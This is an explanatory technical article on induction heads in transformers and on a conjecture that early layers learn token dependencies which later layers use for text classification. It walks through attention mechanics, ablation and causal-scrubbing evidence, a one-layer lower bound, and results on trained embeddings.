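# Induction heads and classification in transformers: do early attention layers learn how tokens depend on one another and later layers classify from the result?

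## What does an attention layer do, and what is being claimed about stacking several?

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text and copies whatever came after it. Most research on induction heads concerns models that predict the next word, where copying is clearly useful. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) conjectured that induction heads also help prepare a transformer to classify text, such as by sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. They suggest that the early layers work out how the words depend on one another and the later layers use the result to choose the label. To understand and test this conjecture, we need to know what a single layer can do.

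### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The review "good, not dull" has three tokens if we ignore the comma. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a machine translation model whose embeddings had 512 numbers each.

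The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at each position in the text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. No computation happens in the stream itself: at any depth it is simply the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer $l$ of a language model as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step that does not matter here):

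$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there for all later layers unless one of them deletes it. Layers communicate only through the stream, so a late layer can use the fact that "not" belongs with "dull" only if an earlier layer has written it there or the late layer computes it itself.

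The feed-forward part of a layer multiplies the vector at a position by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so it can transform only the information already there and relies on attention to bring in information from other positions.

### One attention head, with numbers

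An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add an output to the stream. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at each position. The larger the product, the more of that position's value the head brings over. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues,

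$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it long vectors would give very large products, which push the softmax into a region where training barely changes anything.

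Suppose a head is processing "dull" in "good, not dull", each key has four entries, and the query at "dull" is (2, 0, 1, 0). All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (2, 0) |
| not | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 3) |
| dull | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (−2, 0) |

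The weighted sum of the values is 0.09 × (2, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 3) + 0.24 × (−2, 0), or about (−0.3, 2.0). A fourth learned matrix maps this back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the vector at "dull". If the first number of a value stands for praise or blame and the second for negation, then the vector at "dull" now indicates that there is a negation nearby. Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of every head as moving information from one position to another. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices separately determine what moves, so a head can do one well and fail at the other.

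### Why word order needs help

That calculation did not depend on the order of the tokens. If the review is rearranged as "dull, not good", the head computes the same query for "dull", the same three keys, the same weights and the same output, even though the verdict is now the opposite. A transformer therefore needs separate information about position. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines to each embedding, with values that depend only on the position. Current language models typically use rotary encoding, which Zhang and colleagues describe as acting on the queries and keys inside each head without changing the embeddings.

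### Predicting the next token and labelling a whole text

A language model learns by predicting the next token. It uses the vector at position $i$ to predict token $i+1$, so position $i$ must have no access to anything later, or the task would be trivial. The device that ensures this is the causal mask. In the form that *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026) gives, the model adds a number $M_{i,j}$ to each score before the softmax:

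$$M_{i,j} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad M_{i,j} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i$$

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. In "good, not dull", the first token can attend only to itself, the second to the first two, and the third to all three. The table above is therefore the same with or without the mask.

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains that a masked model with two or more layers can recover word order without position information, while a masked model with one layer cannot. In a single layer, the last position attends to the same collection of tokens whether the sequence is *a b c* or *b a c*. But the first layer also changes the vector at *a*, which contains only *a* when *a* comes first and some of *b* as well when *b* comes first. A second layer can use that difference to distinguish the two orders.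 This benefit of a second layer is separate from induction heads. Without a mask, the model needs explicit position information to recover word order.

Classification does not need a mask, because the label is not part of the text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that uses the words on both sides of each token in every layer, and showed that adding one output layer was enough to adapt it to many tasks. To classify a whole text, such models add an extra cls token, which attends to all the other tokens and collects a weighted summary of them. The output layer turns the final cls vector into a probability for each label, so this vector has to contain everything the classifier needs from the text (*MaxPoolBERT*, 2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports evidence that other tokens and intermediate layers contain useful information that the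 cls vector lacks.

Wu and colleagues analysed about the smallest model of this kind. Its one attention layer uses the cls vector as the query and the token embeddings as both keys and values. The layer outputs a weighted average of the embeddings. The dot product of that average with an output vector gives a score, whose sign is the predicted label. The model has no position information, so it must give "good, not dull" and "dull, not good" the same score and get one of them wrong. To get both right, a network has to record which word "not" goes with before the cls token averages everything together, and the conjecture is that earlier layers do this.

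The standard account of induction heads comes from causally masked models, in which a head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. A BERT-style classifier attends in both directions, so a head that looks for an earlier occurrence of a token must use position information to distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. Evidence from causally masked models may carry over to such classifiers, but it does not necessarily do so.

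### Labels from training and labels from the prompt

"Classification" covers two different tasks. In fixed-label classification, the model learns what each label means during training, and that meaning never changes. Sentiment analysis is the usual example, and Wu and colleagues used it for their experiments, with film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp.

In in-context classification, examples in the prompt define the labels. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave language models a dozen sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then a new sentence to label. For example, a pleasant evening with friends was labeled "foo", while cold soup and a rude waiter were labeled "bar". The models could not have learned what "foo" meant from their training text. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt without changing the sentences,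 the models' preferred answer switched.

The same architecture can learn to use labelled examples in its input or to memorize labels during training, and the two skills can compete. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth to label. In one version each character kept its label throughout training, so a model could use either the examples or a memorized label. They tested use of the examples on new characters with freshly assigned labels, and memory on familiar characters that did not appear among the examples. The ability to use the examples rose early, then slowly declined as memory improved. In another version they reassigned the labels in every sequence, which made memorizing them useless, and all four configurations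 they tried ended close to 100% accuracy.

The conjecture began with fixed-label classification. But induction heads, which are central to it, use information from earlier in the same text, which is what in-context classification requires. Evidence that induction heads help a model classify with the labels "foo" and "bar" therefore supports the conjecture less than it may seem to, because a sentiment classifier could rely only on what it has learned about words.

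### Three meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" in "causal mask" means only that later tokens cannot influence earlier positions. Papers on transformers also use the word in two other ways.

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) use "causal" to describe how a sequence was generated. They generate artificial sequences from a hidden graph, in which an arrow from position $j$ to position $i$ means that the token at $i$ was drawn from a distribution that depends on the token at $j$. In one example, tokens 2 and 3 both depend on token 1, token 4 depends on token 2, and token 5 depends on token 3. In the simplest case, every token depends on the one just before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. They call this graph the "latent causal structure"; a plainer name is the dependency graph. It is much more specific than the mask,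 which allows position 5 to attend to positions 1 to 5, while in the graph token 5 depends directly only on token 3.

The remaining sense is the everyday one of cause and effect, which researchers establish by intervening on a model. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from one run of the model into another and see whether the behaviour transfers too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns that one successful patch does not prove that the patched state is the only cause. Nor does a failed patch prove that the state is irrelevant, since the model may contain a second circuit that does the same job. Several interventions that agree and also work on new examples provide much better evidence.

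In the conjecture, "causal" refers to the graph of dependencies between tokens. Wu and colleagues contrast this causal structure with first-order statistics, which are the frequencies of single tokens regardless of order or combination. That contrast makes sense only if the structure is a property of the text. Interventions on the model are a way to test the conjecture, but they can show that a head matters for the label without showing whether it is related to the dependencies between tokens.

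### The conjecture and its four claims

Wu and colleagues proved that trained embeddings in their one-layer model reflect how often each token occurs under each label. In May 2025, as a direction for future work, they conjectured that in deeper attention models with several heads per layer, the earlier layers form induction heads, which learn how the tokens of a text depend on one another. Later layers would then classify the text from the statistics of the resulting k-tuples, which are combinations of k tokens treated as single units.

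The two reviews above illustrate the idea with k equal to 2. They contain the same three tokens, so counts of single tokens cannot separate them. But one contains the pair "not dull" and the other contains "not good", so a model that kept track of how often each pair occurs in favourable and unfavourable reviews could tell them apart.

For induction heads Wu and colleagues cite *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), where such a head depends on another head, in an earlier layer, that copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The conjecture contains four claims:

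1. Induction heads form in the earlier layers. A deep classifier that worked well without them, or that grew them only near its output, would count against this.
2. These heads capture dependence between tokens. They would fail to do so if they merely matched repeated words, whatever the dependency graph looked like.
3. Later layers decide the label. This would be false of a model in which the early layers had already settled the answer and the later ones passed it along.
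4. The later layers decide it from the statistics of tuples, where a cruder model would add up the evidence from single tokens.

Each claim can be true even if the others are false. A transformer might form induction heads in its early layers but not use them to label a review, or it might compute the label in its late layers just by counting words like "dull". The third claim is the least distinctive of the four, since many accounts of deep networks would predict it without mentioning induction heads. The second and fourth are the conjecture's boldest claims but also its vaguest, because it doesn't specify the size of k or which layers count as "earlier".

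## How does an induction head work?

An induction head raises the probability that "dull" will follow "not dull but not". It does the same for any token A that was followed by any token B earlier in the text, even if the pair never occurred in the training text, so it doesn't rely on memorized phrases. Elhage and colleagues, who discovered these heads in a two-layer model, gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token.

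### Tracing the circuit through two layers

At the last "not" in the example, the head needs to attend to "dull", because "dull" followed the previous "not". But the embedding of "dull" contains nothing about its neighbours. At every position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The vector at "dull" then encodes both "dull" and the "not" before it. These can occupy different directions in the vector, so later layers can read them separately.

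In a later layer, the induction head makes its query from the current token, "not", and its keys from the added information about preceding tokens. Only the key at "dull" matches. The table shows the calculation with invented scores of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. It includes a marker at the start of the text, as in the model Elhage and colleagues studied.

| Position | Token | Preceding token, added by the previous-token head | Score for the query "not" | Weight after softmax |
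|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | not | start marker | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | dull | not | 4 | 0.93 |
| 4 | but | dull | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | not | but | 0 | 0.02 |

The induction head then copies the value at "dull", which carries that word's identity, to the final position. When the model converts the vector there into next-token probabilities, the probability of "dull" is higher as a result. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start marker and has almost no effect. If it has occurred several times with different tokens after it, the head spreads its attention over all of those following tokens, and the output reflects how often each one followed.

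### Matching and copying as separate circuits

A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second pair the OV circuit. An induction head needs a QK circuit that matches and an OV circuit that copies.

A little algebra shows how the matching depends on the earlier head. Write $x_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, and $P$ for the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. If that head attends only to the preceding position, and we ignore all the other heads, the residual stream at position $j$ after the first layer is $x_j + P x_{j-1}$. The induction head multiplies this by its key matrix $W_K$ to get a key. For the query, it multiplies the current token's embedding $x_i$ by its query matrix $W_Q$. Leaving out the scaling,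 the score is

$$(W_Q x_i)^\top W_K\,(x_j + P x_{j-1}) \;=\; x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K P\, x_{j-1}$$

The term ending in $x_j$ compares the current token with the token at position $j$, which doesn't help with induction. The term ending in $x_{j-1}$ compares the current token with the one before position $j$, and in an induction head it is large when the two are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the keys of a later head depend on an earlier head's output. In Q-composition the queries depend on it, and in V-composition the values do. Without composition, a two-layer attention-only model would be a one-layer model with more heads.

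"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tests this account against a model's weights by computing eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and a positive eigenvalue means that the matrix does not reverse the vector. A copying circuit turns a combination of tokens into a higher score for the same combination, so its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. A matching circuit should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. Every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both copying and matching. This is good evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

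Elhage and colleagues later corrected part of their analysis. A software bug had hidden some of the composition in their model, and two of the induction heads also drew on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. So even in this small model, some induction heads used more than a single preceding token.

A model can also do induction without a previous-token head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a follow-up by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports evidence of this in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. This method uses Q-composition and does not require the model to record which token precedes which.

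### Finding induction heads by their behaviour

Reading a mechanism from the weights is much harder in a model with feed-forward layers, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the sequence continued as before, which they call prefix matching, and its output must raise that token's score. Using random tokens rules out a head that copies any word plausible in the context.

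"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines a head's prefix-matching score as the average attention it gives to the correct earlier token when a sequence of 25 random tokens appears four times in a row. The paper also uses a copying score, from −1 to 1, which measures how far the head raises the score of the token it attends to rather than the scores of other tokens. To find previous-token heads, it averages the attention from each position to the one before it on ordinary text.

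Later studies use variants of these scores. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens followed by an exact copy. Its induction score averages the attention that each repeated token gives to whatever came after its first occurrence:

$$I=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} a_{N+j,\,j+1}$$

Here $a_{s,t}$ is the attention from position $s$ to position $t$. The token at position $N+j$ first occurred at position $j$, so an induction head should attend to position $j+1$. A head that always attended there would score 1, and one that spread its attention evenly over the text would score less than 0.001. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) divides the attention by what an even spread would give.

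An attention score of this kind measures only matching, but an induction head must also copy. Olsson and colleagues found some heads in their larger models that matched well but lowered the output score of the token they attended to, so these are not induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training examples promote induction heads, and its method worked less well when it measured only matching. A high attention score in a classifier would therefore show that a head finds earlier occurrences, but we would still need to check what the head does with them.

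### What happened when induction heads formed

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, ranging from models with a single layer to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by comparing each model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. The difference between the two losses shows how much the extra context helps. In-context learning in this sense is broader than learning to classify from labelled examples in a prompt.

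Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Over a narrow window, from about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. This means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with two layers and models with dozens ended up with about the same difference, but one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

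The timing suggests a connection, but the models might instead be learning at that point how to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 snapshots of training for the larger models, so it is less surprising that two changes appeared to coincide.

They therefore changed the architecture. In "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the position before:

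$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixing gives every head direct access to the preceding token, which otherwise requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the rise in in-context learning, and the rise came earlier than usual in two-layer models. This suggests that ordinary one-layer models lack a way to combine neighbouring tokens, although smeared keys might also help a model in ways unrelated to induction.

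The most direct evidence comes from ablation experiments, in which Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from their small models of up to six layers. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The main version of the test deleted a head's output but kept the attention patterns of all later heads unchanged. It could therefore measure what an induction head contributes by copying, but not what a previous-token head contributes by guiding a later head's attention, so a previous-token head could look unimportant in this test and still be essential to the circuit.

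The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the model:

| Evidence | Kind | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | All sizes |
| Smeared keys bring the rise to one-layer models and make it earlier in two-layer models | Intervention on the architecture | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Small models, up to six layers |
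| The weights show how the heads match and copy | Mechanistic | Small attention-only models |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | 13 billion parameters |

Olsson and colleagues consider the causal evidence strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models, both with and without feed-forward layers. The claim that the heads account for most in-context learning is well supported only for attention-only models. Feed-forward layers can interact with the heads, so the effects of removing one head may be hard to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on large models, so they have only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there.

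Their results are also relevant to the conjecture's first claim, that induction heads form in the earlier layers. In small attention-only models, they formed in the last layer. In models of five or six layers with feed-forward parts, they were mostly in the second-to-last layer. But in the models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed before the halfway point. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, looked for induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found them mostly from the middle layers onwards. So the claim fits some deep language models. In a two-layer network, induction heads can form only in the second layer, so a study of such a network could make them look like a feature of final layers in general.

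One head in the 13-billion-parameter model did something close to classification from examples. Olsson and colleagues gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The label depended on a combination: a month with an animal was 0, a month with a fruit 1, a colour with an animal 2 and a colour with a fruit 3. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines with the right combination, compared with about 25% if it had been spread evenly over the lines. The head also passed the usual test for an induction head on random tokens, so this was an induction head using a pair of features to locate a label. But the head was hand-picked, the prompt contained the labels, and Olsson and colleagues did not remove the head to see whether the model's answers got worse.

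### What the simple account leaves out

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The group found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second layer of small attention-only models. They replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this recovered. Making the previous-token head attend exactly to the previous token recovered 99%. Making the induction head attend to exact matches of the form A B … A, and to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing for longer matches, in which A B C … A B leads to C, added another 10%. These rules left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

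Causal scrubbing, which Elhage and colleagues mention in a later update to their paper, is a stricter test. Researchers start with a hypothesis about which information a component uses. They keep that information from the real text and replace everything else with information from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is complete, the model should predict as well as before.

The model in this test had two attention-only layers with eight heads each. The researchers measured its loss on tokens after which induction tends to help. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of that increase it could undo. They first tested the simple account, in which the query comes only from the current token, the keys only from the previous-token head, and the values only from the embeddings of the tokens being copied.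 Tested separately, the restriction on values recovered 90% of the increase, the one on keys 79%, and the one on queries only 51%. Applying all three together recovered just 35%.

Much of the missing information came from other first-layer heads. Some attend largely to the current token, or to earlier copies of it, and so change how the model represents that token before the induction head reads it. Where the induction heads attended also depended on the last three tokens, whereas the simple account has them match only one. The previous-token head didn't always attend to the token immediately before, and in words such as "I've" it could skip the apostrophe and attend to "I". A refined hypothesis that included these effects recovered 89%.

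These results matter for the conjecture, though they don't overturn the basic mechanism. If an induction head compares several tokens at once, the model already has something closer to a k-tuple than to a pair. But the information is spread over several heads, so researchers who remove a single circuit may underestimate what a model can do with combinations of tokens.

The same applies in somewhat larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests GPT-2 small on random sequences followed by an exact copy. Neutralising the model's five recognised induction heads removed 60.8% of the benefit the model got from the repetition. Neutralising a connected group of thirty heads that included those five removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size. Most of the additional heads had almost no effect when tested individually.

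### Why one layer is not enough

An attention head computes each score from the current token and a token it might attend to. In a one-layer model, the token before the one being scored does not affect the score, so "dull" gets the same score whether it follows "not" or "but".

Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention-only models rely instead on skip-trigrams, patterns of the form A … B C in which a head attends from B back to A and adjusts the probability of C. Many of the heads do copy (10 of the 12 in one model), but they copy a token to places where it would be plausible in general, regardless of what it followed earlier in the text. Skip-trigrams also cause errors. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its attention depends on A and B, its output depends on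 A and C, and no part of the head handles all three together.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a general limit. In their task, a transformer must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer does this correctly for every sequence of length $n$ over just three different tokens. If it has $h$ heads, embeddings of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision, then

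$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; c\,n$$

for some fixed positive constant $c$. The size of the model has to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits and can send Bob one message. Bob wants to know one of the bits, but Alice does not know which, so her message must be at least $k$ bits long to guarantee that he can recover it.

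Alice and Bob now build a sequence together. Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a question mark in front of the bit he wants, a 0 in front of each of the others, and another question mark at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the middle one, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The correct output at the end is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is 0, the bit Bob wanted.

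In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all tokens. A token's score and value depend only on that token, its position and the final question mark, so Alice can add up her tokens' contributions without knowing what Bob wrote. She sends Bob her part of the average and its total weight, and he combines them with his own. Her message for all the heads takes a number of bits proportional to $h\,m\,p$. Bob can then work out the answer, so the message must contain at least $k$ bits, where $k$ is about half the length of the sequence.

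The argument fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's bits can contain information about the token Bob put in front of it, so she can no longer compute her share alone. Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, embeddings of fixed length, and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than $n$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough even when the induction head has to match the last $k$ tokens instead of one.

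The theorem does not rely on a causal mask, so it also applies to models that read in both directions. But unless its constant is unusually large, it permits induction in a one-layer model the size of the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Those had 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers in each vector, so at 16 bits of precision the product $h\,m\,p$ is 147,456, far more than their maximum text length of 8,192 tokens. The evidence that such one-layer models did not learn induction comes from experiments. Sanford and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

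The theorem is about looking up what followed an earlier token. A classifier may never have to do that, so the theorem doesn't show that classification needs two layers.

### Joining a pair and looking one up

Papers do not always use "induction head" to mean the same thing. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers for particular tasks, uses it for the whole function that outputs B given A B … A. The circuit, though, splits this function between two kinds of head. The previous-token head joins each token to the one before it, whether or not anything repeats. The induction head looks up an earlier pair that begins with the current token and copies the second token of that pair.

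*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) distinguishes previous-token heads from induction heads in language models with about a billion parameters or more. In Pythia 1B, it identified no head as both. Removing eight previous-token heads reduced the model's accuracy on a synthetic induction task from 4.05% to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads made little difference. The low starting accuracy limits what we can conclude. In OLMoE, removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing the previous-token heads, so the evidence there is much weaker.

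The position-shifting method in GPT-2 can look up what followed an earlier token without first joining tokens into pairs. A previous-token head can also join tokens when there is nothing to look up, as in "Good, not dull", where no token occurs twice. An induction head that matches exact tokens would find no match there, but a previous-token head would still add "not" to the vector at "dull", and a cls token could use the pair to choose the label. Longer reviews do repeat words, but knowing that "dull" followed an earlier "not" is mainly useful for predicting the next word. It is less clear how copying "dull" to a later position would help decide whether the review is favourable. If the early layers of a classifier turn out to combine tokens into pairs, previous-token heads may be enough to explain it.

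## What was proved for one layer, and what was conjectured for more?

For a text $X$ with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the one-layer classifier that Wu and colleagues analysed gives the score

$$f(X)=\frac{\sum_{i} e^{\,p\cdot E_{x_i}}\,(v\cdot E_{x_i})}{\sum_{j} e^{\,p\cdot E_{x_j}}}$$

Here $E_s$ is the embedding of token $s$, $p$ is the embedding of the cls token, and $v$ is the output vector. A positive score means a favourable review (label $+1$), and a negative score means an unfavourable one (label $-1$). An embedding may have thousands of entries, but the model depends on each token's embedding only through two numbers, the dot products $p\cdot E_s$ and $v\cdot E_s$. The first sets how much attention the cls token gives to $s$, and the second sets how far $s$ moves the score up or down. The proofs describe how training produces these two numbers.

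### Signed frequency and the first training step

The signed frequency of a token $s$ compares how often it occurs under each label. For $n$ texts of $T$ tokens each,

$$\alpha_s=\frac{(\text{occurrences of } s \text{ under } +1)-(\text{occurrences of } s \text{ under } -1)}{nT}$$

The first version of the paper's abstract referred only to how frequently a token appears, which could suggest that common words matter most. Wu and colleagues changed this to "average signed frequency" in the version for the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Suppose the training set has only two reviews, "good film" (favourable) and "dull film" (unfavourable). There are four tokens in total, so "good" has a signed frequency of 1/4 and "dull" has −1/4. "Film" is the most common word, but its signed frequency is 0 because it appears once in each review, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

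Training starts with random embeddings and a random $p$, and $v$ stays fixed throughout. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so at first every dot product in the formula is close to 0. The cls token therefore gives each token about the same attention, $1/T$, and the model considers both labels about equally likely. The loss for a text with label $y$ is $\log(1+e^{-y f(X)})$. After one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta_0$, the embedding of $s$ is approximately

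$$E_s^{\text{new}}\approx E_s+\frac{\eta_0}{2}\,\alpha_s\,v$$

Each occurrence of $s$ in a text pushes the embedding of $s$ along $v$ if the label is $+1$ and against $v$ if it is $-1$, in proportion to the attention $1/T$. Averaging these pushes over the $n$ texts gives $\alpha_s v$. The factor of 1/2 is the model's initial error, since the model starts by giving the correct label a probability of 1/2 instead of 1. The gradient also has a component along $p$, but this component depends on differences between the tokens' dot products with $v$, which are still tiny.

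If $v$ has length 1, the dot product $v\cdot E_s$ is now about $\eta_0\alpha_s/2$. In the example, that is $\eta_0/8$ for "good", $-\eta_0/8$ for "dull" and about 0 for "film". The model can already label both reviews correctly, even though it still attends equally to every word.

### Which tokens the cls embedding selects

Wu and colleagues then keep the embeddings fixed and train only $p$, using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For this stage they assume that every text contains exactly one decisive token, one that occurs under only one label, and that all other tokens have a signed frequency of exactly 0. The two-review example meets both conditions, but real reviews do not.

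Under these assumptions, the length of $p$ grows without limit. The loss falls whenever the cls token moves attention from "film" to "good" or "dull", and lengthening $p$ widens the gaps between the tokens' attention scores. If "good" scores 1 higher than "film", then "film" gets 27% of the attention in "good film". If $p$ becomes five times as long, the gap becomes 5 and "film" gets 0.7%. In the limit, the cls token attends only to the tokens with the highest score in each text, which Wu and colleagues call the selected tokens. They prove that the selected tokens always include the decisive token if the first step $\eta_0$ was large enough.

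Many different vectors $p$ would select the same tokens. Training favours the one with the maximum margin, whose direction is that of the shortest $p$ that satisfies

$$p\cdot(E_s-E_{s'})\ge 1$$

for every selected token $s$ and every unselected token $s'$ in the same text. Requiring a gap of at least 1 from the shortest possible vector amounts to finding the largest gap for a given length. If the three starting embeddings in the example are perpendicular and have length 1, the solution adds 1/3 of the embedding of "good" and 1/3 of that of "dull", and subtracts 2/3 of that of "film". The scores are then 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, so both gaps are exactly 1.

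This result assumes that the direction of $p$ converges as $p$ grows, which Wu and colleagues do not prove. The cls token may also select some irrelevant tokens along with the decisive one. These contribute almost nothing to the score, so they weaken it without changing its sign. Wu and colleagues rule out selecting irrelevant tokens if the vocabulary has only one of them, or if selecting the decisive tokens alone gives a clearly larger margin than any other selection.

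The proof for larger vocabularies needs enormous embeddings. The number of entries $d$ must be at least

$$\left(\frac{2816\,T n^2(1+2\eta_0)}{\mu}\right)^{4}$$

where $\mu$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the advantage in margin. For ten texts of three tokens each, this comes to more than $5\times10^{23}$ entries per token. It is only a sufficient condition, and much smaller embeddings may behave in the same way, but we need experiments to find out.

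### What the trained embeddings looked like

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues used embeddings with 2,048 entries and trained everything, including the output vector, until the loss stopped improving. They began with artificial texts of 256 tokens. About 5% of the tokens in each text (roughly 13) were informative, so the label did not depend on a single token. The informative tokens came in eight strengths. The weakest occurred under the "wrong" label 45% of the time and the strongest only 2%. After training, the dot product with $v$ separated positive from negative tokens, and the dot product with $p$ was larger for more informative ones.

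The results were similar for real reviews from IMDB and Yelp. The IMDB data contain 50,000 film reviews with an average length of 239 words. The Yelp data contain reviews of 1,000 to 1,500 characters, with one or two stars counted as negative, four or five as positive, and three-star reviews left out. Words more associated with positive reviews had larger dot products with $v$, and words strongly associated with either class had larger dot products with $p$. The account therefore seems to apply well beyond the conditions of the proof.

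The plots, however, divide the difference between a token's two counts by the number of times that token occurs, whereas signed frequency divides it by the number of tokens in the whole dataset. This makes no real difference for the artificial texts, where every informative token is equally common, but it matters a great deal in real text. A word that occurs 60 times, always in favourable reviews, gets the highest possible value of 1. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 5,500 of them in favourable reviews, gets only 0.1, although its signed frequency is about 17 times as large. Wu and colleagues chose the plots' measure because it gave clearer plots. The experiments show that trained embeddings reflect how strongly each word is associated with one label, which is close but not identical to what the proof predicts after one step.

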